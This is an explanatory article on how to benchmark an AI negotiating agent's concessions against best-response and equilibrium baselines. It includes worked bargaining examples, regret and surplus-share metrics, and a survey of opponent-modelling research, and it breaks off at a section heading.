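# Best-Response and Equilibrium Benchmarks for Judging an AI Negotiator's Concessions

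## What does it mean to score a concession against an ideal negotiator?

A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the other side's terms, including accepting them outright. Calling a concession too large or too small means comparing it with what an ideal negotiator would have offered at that point. Two standards for that ideal are in use, and the same concession can be judged differently under each. The choice between them matters more now that companies let AI agents bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Automatic checks can catch a wrong answer in mathematics or a bug in code. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as price negotiators, points out that negotiation has no such check. Evaluators therefore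 have to build one.

### The terms of a price haggle

Suppose the seller of a second-hand camera would rather keep it than accept less than 200, and the buyer would rather walk away than pay more than 260. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price each would still accept. Any price between them leaves both parties at least as well off as no deal, and negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 60, is the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal, and the price determines how the parties divide it. At 245, the seller gains 45 and the buyer gains 15. If the buyer's limit had been 190, there would have been no surplus, and a good negotiator would have left without a deal.

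Delay reduces the gain. Economists express this with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when it comes one round later. With a factor of 0.9, the same deal at 245 is worth 40.5 to the seller and 13.5 to the buyer if they reach it a round later.

Usually neither side knows the other's limit. A party's type is the set of private characteristics that the other side must guess. In *TERMS-Bench*, the simulated counterpart's type consists of its reservation value, urgency and stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of the negotiation, including histories that never occur.

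A best response is the policy with the highest expected payoff against a given policy of the other side. Suppose the seller has one quote left. The buyer will accept any price up to 230, will accept a price between 230 and 250 half the time, and will refuse anything higher. Quoting 230 brings the seller a sure gain of 30. Quoting 250 brings a gain of 50 half the time, or 25 on average. The best response is 230, even though the buyer might have paid more.

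In a Nash equilibrium, every party's policy is a best response to the others'. Suppose the seller will take nothing below 240 and the buyer will pay nothing above 240. If the seller holds out for more, she loses the deal, and if she settles for less, she gives money away. Likewise, the buyer loses the deal by offering less and overpays by offering more. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, sets out this argument for a game in which both sides state their demands at once. It also holds for 215 or any other price in the zone, which makes equilibrium hard to use as a benchmark.

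### The ideal observer

Perception researchers have a well-developed way of measuring real performance against a computed optimum. *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research* (Geisler, 2010) defines an ideal observer as a hypothetical device that performs optimally in a perceptual task given the available information. *Ideal Observer Theory* (Kersten and Mamassian, 2009) dates the modern notion to the 1950s, when Peterson, Birdsall, Tanner and others were working out a general theory of signal detection.

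Their simplest case is a lamp with a switch that someone has set to high or low. The observer gets one noisy reading of the light and must guess the setting. Computing the ideal guess requires the prior (how often the switch is on high), the likelihood (how probable each reading is under each setting) and how bad each kind of error is. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a probability for each setting, and the ideal observer picks the guess with the lowest expected loss. If both settings are equally common and both errors equally bad, it guesses "high" whenever the reading is more probable under high than under low. If high is the more common setting, it also guesses "high" for somewhat dimmer readings.

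A human then performs the same task on the same kind of readings. The ideal observer also makes mistakes because the readings are noisy, and its error rate shows how hard the task is. One standard score, efficiency, is the number of readings the ideal observer needs divided by the number the human needs to do equally well. A human who needs 100 readings where the ideal observer needs 50 has an efficiency of one half.

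Much of this carries over to the camera sale. The hidden state is the buyer's type, the readings are his offers, refusals and messages, the action is the seller's next price, and the cost is profit forgone. The rule that the ideal sees only what the test subject sees also applies, because an evaluator who consults the buyer's secret limit before judging the seller is scoring luck. For example, a seller who settles at 210 with a buyer who would have paid 260 has not necessarily blundered. If nothing in the buyer's conduct pointed to 260, an ideal negotiator might also have settled at 210.

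The first problem is the likelihood. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides how switch settings produce readings, and the lamp behaves the same way whatever the observer will conclude. A buyer, however, gains if the seller concludes that he is poor or indifferent. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, notes that a buyer may reject a price he finds acceptable in the hope that the seller will revise her beliefs and offer a better one. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, trace the difficulty of learning in bargaining to this incentive to misrepresent.

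Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Both submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the most efficient equilibrium of this game, a buyer who values the item at 90 offers about 68, and a seller whose cost is 30 asks for 45. If the buyer's offer is read as a statement of his value, it is about 22 too low. The seller can infer the value of 90 from the offer of 68 only if she knows the rule the buyer uses to set his offer, and that rule is a best response to the one she uses to set her price.

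*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an automated negotiator that narrows its estimate of the opponent's value after each outright refusal, treating the refused price as a verified bound on that value. This is correct if the buyer accepts every price that leaves him a gain, but it is wrong if he refuses 60 because he expects to be offered 50 next, and he then profits from the error.

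The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates the underlying distinction with a traveller who must cross a river. One bridge lies under a cliff where rocks fall, and another is full of cobras. By watching, the traveller can estimate the chance of death at each, say 10% and 20%, and his plans don't change those chances. But if an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at whichever bridge she expects him to use, her choice depends on her guess about his, and his depends on his guess about hers, so he has no fixed frequency to estimate.

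### Two baselines

To compute the best-response baseline, the evaluator takes the counterpart's policy as given, including any randomness, and finds the policy with the highest expected payoff against it, whether or not the counterpart is sensible. This is the ideal observer in its original, decision-theoretic sense, with the counterpart's policy supplying the likelihood. The approach descends from Howard Raiffa's 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. According to Tsay and Bazerman's *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation* (2009), Raiffa sought the best advice for one negotiator given an accurate description of the other, rather than a game theory about "impeccably rational, supersmart people". *Negotiation Analysis*, a review of the field, likewise holds that advice to one side need not assume that the other is fully rational in the game-theoretic sense. In Zhang and colleagues'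 software, the counterpart follows a fixed probabilistic rule that the evaluator can see and the evaluated agent cannot. They say their reference policy is optimal only for that counterpart and those rules, and is "not a claim of human-optimal negotiation".

The equilibrium baseline assumes that the counterpart also plays a best response. The evaluator specifies the game (who moves when, the payoffs, who knows what, and how probable each type is), solves for policies that are best responses to one another, and scores the agent against the policy the solution assigns to its role. Because bargainers move in turn and hold private information, the usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every move is optimal given the player's beliefs and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The calculation produces the likelihood of each move given the counterpart's type,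 which the best-response evaluator has to supply as an input. Liang and Xu use this kind of baseline for a buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it, who bargain over a quantity and a payment. Their equilibrium gives reference values for how soon the two should agree and how they should divide the surplus.

### Distance, regret and share of surplus

Given a baseline, an evaluator can measure the distance between the agent's offer and the baseline's offer, or the regret, which is the baseline's expected payoff minus the agent's against the same counterpart. The evaluator can also leave the baseline out and report the share of the surplus that the agent captured. In the camera example, if the seller has one last quote and the buyer will accept any price up to 240 but nothing higher, the best response is to quote 240, for a gain of 40.

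| Seller's quote | Distance from ideal offer | Seller's gain | Regret | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 67% |
| 242 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 225 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 42% |

A quote of 242 is nearly perfect by distance, while 225 is poor, but 242 is the worst quote in the table by regret because it loses the whole deal for the sake of 2. Distance doesn't reflect how sharply the payoff drops just above 240.

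It also doesn't account for plateaus. Suppose instead that the buyer's cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere from 200 to 260. The best quote is now 230, which the buyer accepts half the time, for an expected gain of 15. A quote of 242 is 12 too high, but the buyer still accepts it 30% of the time, so the expected gain is 12.6. This error is six times as large as the one in the table, but it costs 2.4 instead of 40.

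Experimental economists studying auctions disagreed about whether to judge subjects by their bids or by the expected payoffs they gave up. In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays what he bid. Researchers had rejected simple equilibrium models of these auctions because subjects' bids differed from the predicted ones. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that they should have measured expected payoffs instead, and that on this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the models. One reply from Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose research he was criticising, in a paper of the same title, was that nobody can call a forgone payoff small without assuming how much the subject cares about money. That objection is much weaker when the subject is an AI agent whose instructions specify what to maximise.

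Their other reply was that Harrison reported only medians. Most bids in an auction have little chance of winning, so the median bidder forgoes almost nothing whatever he bids, and the median doesn't reflect the few expensive errors. In one series of their experiments, risk-neutral equilibrium bidding would have earned subjects $48.42 on average, but they earned $22.48. Medians can distort negotiation scores in the same way, because an agent that negotiates well nine times and ruins the tenth deal still has low median regret.

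Averages can also look reassuring, though with better reason. *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1997) found average losses of $0.03 to $0.64 per player in games with stakes between $2 and $30. It also allowed for the possibility that a move that is wrong given how opponents actually play may be right given what the player has had a chance to learn.

Regret doesn't show whether an agent conceded too much or too little. A seller who quotes 242 has conceded too little and has a regret of 40, while one who quotes 225 has conceded too much and has a regret of 15. Both regrets are positive, so a verdict of "too much" also needs the sign of the distance. Regret can be negative against an equilibrium baseline, because an agent can beat that baseline if the counterpart doesn't play its part of the equilibrium. No agent can beat a best-response baseline on average.

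Share of surplus is the easiest of these to compute and explain. Zhang and colleagues average it over all negotiations in which a deal was possible, counting a failure to agree as zero, so the score equals the agreement rate times the average share in the deals that closed. An agent that closes 90% of feasible deals and takes half the surplus in each scores 45%. But the score doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the task, and the ideal observer was introduced to make that adjustment. Against a camera buyer who will never go above 210, a perfect seller gets 10 of the 60 in surplus, or 17%, and scores lower than a mediocre seller with a more flexible buyer. A share calculated from the price alone also ignores delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sale at 240 is worth 40 to the seller in the first round but only about 29 in the fourth.

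### A two-round example

A smaller game than the camera haggle illustrates the two baselines. A seller has an item that costs her nothing, so her reservation value is 0. She faces one buyer, who values the item at 100 with probability 0.6 and at 50 with probability 0.4. Both know these probabilities, but only the buyer knows his actual value.

In round one the seller quotes a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. If he refuses, she quotes a second price. If he refuses again, the game ends and both get nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so the same deal is worth half as much to both sides in round two. A sale at 40 in round one gives the seller 40 and the buyer 60 or 10, depending on whether he values the item at 100 or 50. The same sale in round two gives her 20 and him 30 or 5.

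The game is a simplified version of what Wolitzky presents as a standard model, in which a seller names a price each period and a buyer with a private value accepts or rejects it. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983) had earlier solved a two-period bargaining game using perfect Bayesian equilibrium in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. Only the seller makes offers, by design, because a buyer's offers would also signal the buyer's private value, and Wolitzky remarks that such games have many equilibria.

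The evaluated agent is the seller, and the concession to be scored is her cut from the first price to the second. Suppose the seller opens at 80 and the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 50 had to refuse. A buyer who values it at 100 could have accepted and gained 20, but if he expects a second price of 50, waiting is worth 25 to him, half of what he would gain at that price without the delay. How far the seller should now lower her price depends on how often buyers who value the item at 100 refuse the first offer. An evaluator takes that frequency as given when using the best-response baseline, but must derive it, along with the seller's prices, from the rules of the game when using the equilibrium baseline.

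## How is the best response to a fixed counterpart computed?

In the two-round game, the seller has opened at 80 and the buyer has refused. For a given buyer policy, we can calculate her best next price exactly. Most of the errors in a best-response baseline come from how the modeller chooses to specify that policy.

### The counterpart as a rule for replying

The buyer's policy might be, for example, to accept 80 in round one with probability 0.7 if he values the item at 100. The evaluator needs acceptance probabilities even for prices the seller never quoted, because the calculation compares her actions with every alternative she had.

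A counterpart is fixed if the same history always leads to the same probabilities for its next move. It can still react to the agent, like a buyer who raises his bid by 5 whenever the seller comes down by 5. The simulated counterparts of Zhang and colleagues react too. With the default settings and medium urgency, an aggressive counterpart from their toughest group moves about 16% of the way from its last offer to its reservation value each round if the agent has not conceded lately, but only about 3% if the agent has been conceding 5% of the price range per round. A best-response calculation has to account for this slowdown when evaluating a concession.

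A fixed counterpart never adapts its rule to the agent. For example, it won't start refusing good offers because this agent tends to give in at the end.

Fixing the counterpart's policy turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models negotiation as a game in which each party sees only part of the situation, and stresses that the performance of any policy depends on the policies of the others. Once the evaluator has fixed those, the counterpart is part of the environment, and the negotiator faces a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, one decision-maker makes a series of choices without seeing the full state of the world, but knows how probable each response to her actions is in each state. Here the hidden part of the state is the buyer's type.

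### From replies to beliefs

The seller's prior is the 60% chance that the buyer values the item at 100. After each reply, Bayes' rule multiplies each buyer type's probability by the chance that this type would have replied that way, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose buyers who value the item at 100 refuse an opening price of 80 with probability r, and buyers who value it at 50 always refuse. After a refusal, the probability that the buyer values the item at 100 is 0.6r / (0.6r + 0.4). If r is 0, a buyer who refuses must value it at 50. If r is 0.5, the probability that the buyer values it at 100 falls from 60% to 43%. If r is 1, the refusal carries no information and the probability stays at 60%.

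Suppose also that in the last round the buyer accepts any price up to his value. Then only two quotes are worth considering: 50, which always sells, and 100, which sells only if he values the item at 100. The higher quote earns more on average when the probability that he values the item at 100 is above one half, which happens when r is above two thirds. The seller should therefore drop her price from 80 to 50 if r is below two thirds and raise it to 100 if r is above.

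### Working backwards from the last round

The seller's price affects whether the buyer accepts now and, if he refuses, what she believes when she sets the next price. Backward induction accounts for both effects. The evaluator finds the seller's best price and expected payoff in the last round for every belief she could hold by then, uses those payoffs as the value of continuing from the round before, and repeats this back to the first round.

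In the general case the buyer can make offers too. Call his latest offer x, the seller's current belief b and the history h. The most she can expect from this point on is

V(b, h) = max { u(x), 0, max over p of Q(p) }

where u(x) is her gain from accepting x, 0 is what she gets by walking away, and Q(p) is her expected payoff from quoting a price p:

Q(p) = Σ_t b(t) × [ P(accept | t, h, p) × u(p) + δ × Σ_y P(y | t, h, p) × V(b′, h′) ]

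For each type t, the bracket adds the gain if that type accepts p to the value of continuing after any other reply y, multiplied by the discount factor δ. Here b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after y, and h′ is the longer history. A buyer who walks out contributes nothing, and V is zero when no rounds remain.

The same equation determines when to accept. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (2013) derives the rule that a negotiator should take an offer if it is worth at least as much as continuing. Suppose a counterpart makes random offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. With one more offer to come, continuing is worth 0.5, so the negotiator should take anything better now. With two more to come, continuing is worth 0.625, because the negotiator can take the next offer if it is above 0.5 and otherwise wait for the last one.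 An ideal negotiator therefore settles for less as the remaining offers run out, even if delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal.

Zhang and colleagues warn against computing Q(p) by multiplying the average chance of refusal by the average value of carrying on, because the types that refuse an offer are not average types. Suppose a buyer accepts any price up to his value in either round, and a seller opens at 100, which he refuses 40% of the time. If she forgets that only buyers with a value of 50 refuse, she will think that a second quote of 100 still has a 60% chance of acceptance, and she will value holding firm at 60 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = 72. In fact, no buyer who refused the first quote will pay 100, so holding firm earns her 60.

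For realistic negotiations, the evaluator has to restrict beliefs and prices to a grid, which makes the baseline approximate. Zhang and colleagues use about 300 types, 50 price levels and 10 rounds, which one computer can handle. They also simplify the problem by giving the reference policy the tone label behind each of the counterpart's messages, whereas the evaluated agent has to infer the tone from the wording. Because of this extra information, the reference policy's score is an upper bound on what an agent could achieve. Narrower problems need less computing. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* finds the best sequence of offers for given beliefs in a time that grows roughly with the square of the number of possible deals, whereas trying every sequence would be impractical.

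### A myopic buyer and a stubborn buyer

The two-round game is small enough to solve by hand. A myopic buyer accepts any price up to his value in either round instead of waiting for a lower one. If the seller opens at 50, she sells at once and earns 50. If she opens at a price p above 50 and up to 100, buyers with a value of 100 accept and the others refuse. A refusal therefore means the value is 50, so her best second quote is 50, which sells for certain and is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 after the delay. Her expected payoff is 0.6p + 0.4 × 25, which is highest at p = 100. Her best plan is to ask for 100 and then 50, which earns 70 on average.

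A stubborn buyer refuses any price above 50 in round one, whatever his value, and accepts any price up to his value in round two. If the seller opens above 50, she loses a round and learns nothing about his value, so her belief stays at 60%. Her best second quote is then 100, which earns 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. Her best plan is therefore to ask for 50 at once, which earns 50.

| Seller's plan | Payoff against the myopic buyer | Payoff against the stubborn buyer |
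|---|---|---|
| 100, then 50 | 70 | 25 |
| 100, then 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 at once | 50 | 50 |

The seller who opened at 80 made a mistake against either buyer, but backward induction gives the best move after every history, including those that only a mistake could produce. The evaluator can therefore score her second price separately from her first. If she now cuts to 50, that is the best move against the myopic buyer but too large a cut against the stubborn one, because a quote of 100 would bring 60 on average in that round instead of 50.

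The second verdict depends on the rules of the game as well as on the buyer. Zhang and colleagues do not allow a seller to raise her price from one offer to the next. Under that rule, the seller can ask for at most 80 in round two, which earns 48 on average, so the cut to 50 becomes correct against the stubborn buyer too.

Neither buyer tries to get the best deal he can. A strategic buyer who values the item at 100 would reject a price of 100 if he expected an offer of 50 to follow.

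### Earlier models of the opponent

Researchers in automated negotiation used these methods long before language models. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, described Bazaar, a negotiator that revises its beliefs after every offer and chooses its action by a recursive equation much like the one above. In their example, a buyer thinks a supplier's reservation value, or limit, is equally likely to be $100 or $90, and believes that suppliers usually ask for 17% more than their limit. He therefore puts the chance of an opening price of $117 at 0.30 if the limit is $100 and at 0.05 if it is $90. When the supplier asks for $117, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the $100 limit from 50% to 85.7%. The buyer's estimate of the limit, which he also uses as his next offer, rises from $95 to $98.57.

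A supplier who knew about this reasoning could exploit it. With a limit of $90, she would ordinarily ask for about $105, but asking for $117 gets her a better offer. Each side can go on guessing about the other's guesses without end, which is called the outguessing regress. Bazaar stops this regress by treating the other party as something to form beliefs about. Zeng and Sycara acknowledge that this ignores part of the strategic side of the game.

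They also ran 500 simulations for each combination of learning and non-learning agents. The learners set each offer between their own limit and their estimate of the other side's, using a simple formula rather than solving the recursive equation. When only the buyer learned, he did better for himself than when both sides learned, as one would expect against a supplier with a fixed rule. But the outcome measure was a joint score that peaks at 0.25 when the parties split the surplus evenly, so the buyer's extra gain lowered the score, even though a best-response baseline would count it as a better result. Runs with one learner scored lowest, at 0.15, compared with 0.18 when neither side learned and 0.22 when both did.

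Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, applied the idea to deals with several issues, such as the salary and other terms of a job. The hidden type is then how much the opponent cares about each issue, and the agent typically has only 5 to 30 moves to learn it from. To make this manageable, they assumed that the opponent starts with its favourite deal and gives up 5% of its maximum utility each round. The agent considers a guess about the opponent's preferences more probable if, under that guess, the opponent's bids have followed this schedule. In a test with four issues, the learning agent reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the other side. An agent that conceded by a formula, without modelling the opponent, got 0.64 and the other side got 0.56.

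The method's weak point is its assumption that the opponent concedes on a schedule. Suppose an opponent repeats its favourite bid for ten rounds, by which time the schedule implies that the bid is worth only half the maximum to it. The learner then lowers its estimate of how much the opponent values that bid. Hindriks and Tykhonov caution that assuming too much certainty about the opponent's tactic can produce incorrect results. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends their method with a language model that extracts evidence from what the opponent says, but it still assumes by default that the opponent's offers follow a concession pattern.

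In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) used a language model to infer negotiators' private priorities from their conversations. The negotiators were people bargaining over food, water and firewood, each with one of six possible rankings of the three. The model scored how well the conversation fitted each ranking, and Bayes' rule turned the scores into probabilities. The mean squared error of those probabilities was 0.085, compared with 0.139 when all six rankings are given equal probability. Cui and Lin acknowledge that the scores only stand in for true likelihoods. The model also rescores the whole conversation at every turn, so early remarks count more than once.

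Correct beliefs about the counterpart didn't guarantee good moves, either. Cui and Lin trained a second model to imitate the system and examined 181 of its decisions. Its top-ranked guess was correct in 116 of them, but in 67 of those, its action differed from what a planner would have chosen given the same stated beliefs. An evaluator who checks only what an agent believes about the counterpart will miss these errors.

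### The optimal schedule of concessions

Other work concentrated on how fast to concede. Many automated negotiators lower their demands by a formula based on the time left. In *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues objected that designers chose the shape of this concession curve more or less arbitrarily. They used backward induction to derive the best curve against a counterpart who, like the myopic buyer, accepts any offer within her limit.

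In their example, a seller will accept no less than $250,000 for a house, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $250,000 to $300,000. The seller should ask for $275,000 with one offer left, start at $281,250 with two left, and start at $293,055 with ten left.

This seller learns nothing from a refusal, so after the buyer turns down $281,250, he still acts as if she might pay $300,000. A seller who updated his beliefs would ask for about $283,300 and then about $266,700, because after the first refusal the buyer's limit must be below $283,300. His expected gain over $250,000 would be about $16,700. The seller who doesn't learn gains about $14,800 on average, but his own calculation puts the gain at about $19,500. With 100 offers, the same calculation puts it at 96% of the $50,000 range, although the average buyer will pay only $25,000 above the seller's limit. Baarslag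 and colleagues point out this overestimate and explain that it grows with the number of rounds.

The schedule still worked well. Baarslag and colleagues tested it against a range of automated opponents, including the top three agents from a 2012 competition, and it earned more than every other bidding strategy they tried. (The tests ignored the opponents' counter-offers and used only their decisions to accept or refuse.) So a rough model of the counterpart can give better advice than a rule of thumb and still be a poor benchmark. If an evaluator used the predicted $19,500 as the baseline, even a perfect seller would have a regret of nearly $2,900.

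### Where the counterpart's policy comes from

If an evaluator writes the policy by hand and then runs it as the simulated counterpart, there is no modelling error, and the baseline is exact for that simulator apart from the effects of the grid. However, the score doesn't measure how well the agent would do against other counterparts. In the two-round game, a seller who asks for 100 and then 50 has no regret against the myopic buyer, but she has a regret of 25 against the stubborn buyer, which is half of what a perfect seller would have earned.

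Policies estimated from records are closer to real behaviour. In *Optimal Bargaining on Ebay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Green and Plunkett trained neural networks on a large set of eBay negotiations to behave like human buyers and sellers, then trained a separate learner to play optimally against them. According to *The Science of the Deal* (2022), a later account of the project, the trained buyer starts lower than human buyers do and bargains for longer. As a seller, the learner treats offers as signals of what the buyer would pay and how desirable the item is, signals that human sellers ignore.

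Small errors in such estimates can change the best response. Suppose an evaluator of the two-round game has records of ten buyers who valued the item at 100 and received an opening quote of 80. If six of them refused, the estimate of r is 0.6 and the seller should cut her quote to 50. If seven had refused, the estimate would be 0.7 and she should raise it to 100. Real records seldom include the buyer's value, so the evaluator has to infer that too.

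Optimisation makes this worse because it selects the offers for which the model predicts the most generous replies, and some of those predictions will be too generous. Such errors are most likely for unusual offers. If few people in the records opened very low, the model has little evidence about how sellers respond to very low openings, yet the trained buyer favours those openings.

A third option is to list several candidate policies and give each a probability. The buyer's type then includes the rule he follows, and the rest of the method stays the same. Say the seller thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer is myopic and a 40% chance that he is stubborn. If she opens at 100, she has a 36% chance of selling at that price. A refusal raises the probability that he is stubborn from 40% to 62.5% and lowers the probability that he values the item at 100 to 37.5%, so she should ask for 50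 next. This plan earns 52 on average, slightly more than the 50 she would get by asking for 50 at once. If the chance of a myopic buyer were below five ninths, asking for 50 at once would be better.

A set of candidate policies can protect against a bad guess only if at least one is close to the buyer's actual policy. Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed policies, so when the buyer follows an unlisted one, the evaluator may grow confident in whichever listed policy resembles it. Zeng and Sycara cite a theorem that learners end up predicting each other accurately if their initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can happen. They add that real negotiations rarely meet the theorem's conditions and may end long before the beliefs settle.

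One remedy is to add candidates during play. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) discusses methods that build new candidates from the opponent's observed behaviour. Another remedy is to include candidates of varying sophistication. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) deals with an agent that picks from a fixed library of policies while unsure how rational its opponent is. A level-k library starts with a naive policy, and each further policy is a best response to the one before.

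All of these sources can also fail because real counterparts may change their rule once the agent changes its own. The people in the eBay records were responding to other people. If many buyers adopted the trained buyer's habits, sellers would find that a low opening offer no longer meant the buyer had little to spend, and would have reason to respond differently. A model that accurately describes past behaviour could then mispredict what the new policy would earn.

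Regret needs a different definition in that case. Policy regret accounts for what another policy would have earned after the counterpart had adapted to it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies it in games where each side sees only part of the state. Computing policy regret requires knowing how the counterpart's rule would change with the agent's policy, and records of negotiations under the old policy do not contain this information.

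## How is the equilibrium benchmark computed?

An evaluator who has no records of how a counterpart would adapt can instead derive the counterpart's policy from its interests. The equilibrium benchmark derives both sides' policies together in this way. If both parties know everything about each other, the calculation reduces to a short formula.

### Alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. If the responder refuses a proposal, he makes his own one round later. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by d1 for the party who proposes first and by d2 for the other party. Both know these discount factors and the size of the surplus.

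The calculation is easier to follow if the number of rounds is limited at first, a version that Crawford credits to Ingolf Ståhl. With one round, the responder can only take the offer or get nothing, so the proposer keeps the whole surplus. With two rounds, the responder would take everything in round two, which is worth d2 to him in round one, so the first proposer offers him d2 and keeps 1 − d2. With three rounds, the first proposer would take everything in round three, so the responder would offer her d1 in round two and keep 1 − d1. She therefore needs to offer him only d2(1 − d1) in round one.

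If both factors are 0.9, her share is 100% with one round, 10% with two, 91% with three, 18% with four and 84% with five. The party who makes the last proposal has the advantage, but this advantage shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

With no last round, she faces the same situation every time her turn comes. Let x be the share she keeps when she proposes, and y the share he keeps when he proposes. Each offers the other exactly what waiting is worth:

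1 − x = d2 × y  and  1 − y = d1 × x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2(1 − d1x), and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1d2)

In the camera sale, the seller's limit is 200 and the surplus is 60. If both sides know this and the seller proposes first, the formula gives these prices:

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
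| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 231.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 256.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 209.38 |

The more patient party gets more. With equal patience, the first proposer still gets slightly more than half, because a responder who refuses must wait a round. If the buyer opened instead, the price would be 228.42. As both factors approach 1, this advantage disappears and the parties split the surplus evenly.

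### Why only one equilibrium survives

As with simultaneous demands, almost any price can be a Nash equilibrium here, because it can depend on an empty threat. Suppose the buyer's policy is to refuse every price above 210, and the seller's is to ask for 210. If the seller asked for 211 instead, the buyer would gain 49 by accepting and only 45 by waiting a round for 210, so he would not carry out his threat.

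In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the policies are best responses to each other after every history, including histories they would never produce. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, calls Rubinstein's game a beautiful example of how much this requirement rules out.

The equations for x and y describe one such equilibrium, but there might be others. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, rule them out with an argument that Rasmusen (2001) tentatively traces to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the most that the first proposer gets in any equilibrium, and m the least that the responder gets in any equilibrium when it is his turn to propose. She can't get more than 1 − d2m, because he can refuse and get at least m a round later. He can't get less than 1 − d1M, because she accepts anything better than waiting for M. Together, these bounds imply that M is at most (1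 − d2)/(1 − d1d2). Exchanging "most" and "least" in the argument shows that she never gets less than this either.

The parties agree in the first round because delay destroys value that the proposer could keep. If they were going to settle in round three, the seller could make a first-round offer worth slightly more to the buyer than waiting for that deal, and keep most of the value the delay would have destroyed.

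This benchmark has no gradual concession. With both discount factors at 0.9, the seller asks for 231.58 at once and would ask for the same price on any later turn, however many refusals came before it. If she opens at 250, the buyer refuses and offers 228.42. She should accept immediately, because a gain of 28.42 now is worth as much to her as 31.58 a round later. Opening high therefore delays the sale by a round without raising the price.

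### Adding private information

Many real negotiations involve delay, and Wolitzky describes private information as a leading explanation. Private information also complicates the definition of equilibrium, because the seller's best response after a refusal depends on her beliefs about the buyer's value.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore includes beliefs. *Bargaining with Binary Private Information* (Dilmé, 2024) defines it for a seller who quotes prices to a buyer with one of two possible values, a setting that generalizes the two-round example. The equilibrium consists of a policy for the seller, a policy for each type of buyer, and the seller's belief after every history. Each policy must be optimal after every history, but the belief has to follow Bayes' rule only after histories with positive probability.

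These requirements are circular because the seller's belief after a refusal depends on which buyers refuse, their decisions depend on the price they expect next, and that price depends on her belief. The evaluator therefore solves the game by looking for policies and beliefs that are consistent with one another.

### Solving the two-round game

The buyer's value is 100 with probability 0.6 and 50 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.5. In round two he accepts any price up to his value, so the seller's best price in that round is 50 if she thinks the chance that his value is 100 is below one half, and 100 if she thinks it is above. At exactly one half, either price earns her 50 on average in that round.

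In round one, a buyer with a value of 50 refuses any price above 50. If a buyer with a value of 100 expects a price of 50 next, waiting is worth 25 to him, so he accepts at most 75. At any price between 50 and 75, his expectation is correct. He accepts, so only buyers with a value of 50 refuse, and after a refusal the seller does ask for 50. Asking for 75 therefore earns her

0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 50 = 55

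At a price above 75, a buyer with a value of 100 can't always accept or always refuse in equilibrium. If he always accepted, the seller would conclude from a refusal that the value was 50 and cut her price to 50, so he would do better to refuse. If he always refused, a refusal would leave her 60% sure that his value was 100, and she would ask for 100. He would then gain nothing by waiting and would do better to accept.

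He must therefore randomise, and so must the seller. She is willing to randomise only if her belief after a refusal is one half, which requires him to refuse two thirds of the time. If the opening price was 80, she must then ask for 50 with probability 0.8 and for 100 otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20 to him, the same as he would gain by accepting 80.

At these higher prices, the seller sells in round one only 20% of the time. An opening price p earns her 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5 × 50, which reaches its maximum of 40 when p is 100. Asking for 50 in round one earns her 50. Her equilibrium policy is therefore to ask for 75 and then 50, a concession of 25.

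The solution also covers a seller who has opened at 80 and been refused. Her belief is now one half, so 50 and 100 are equally good second prices against a buyer who follows the equilibrium. Her mistake was opening at 80, which reduced her expected payoff from 55 to 36.

### What a price cut does

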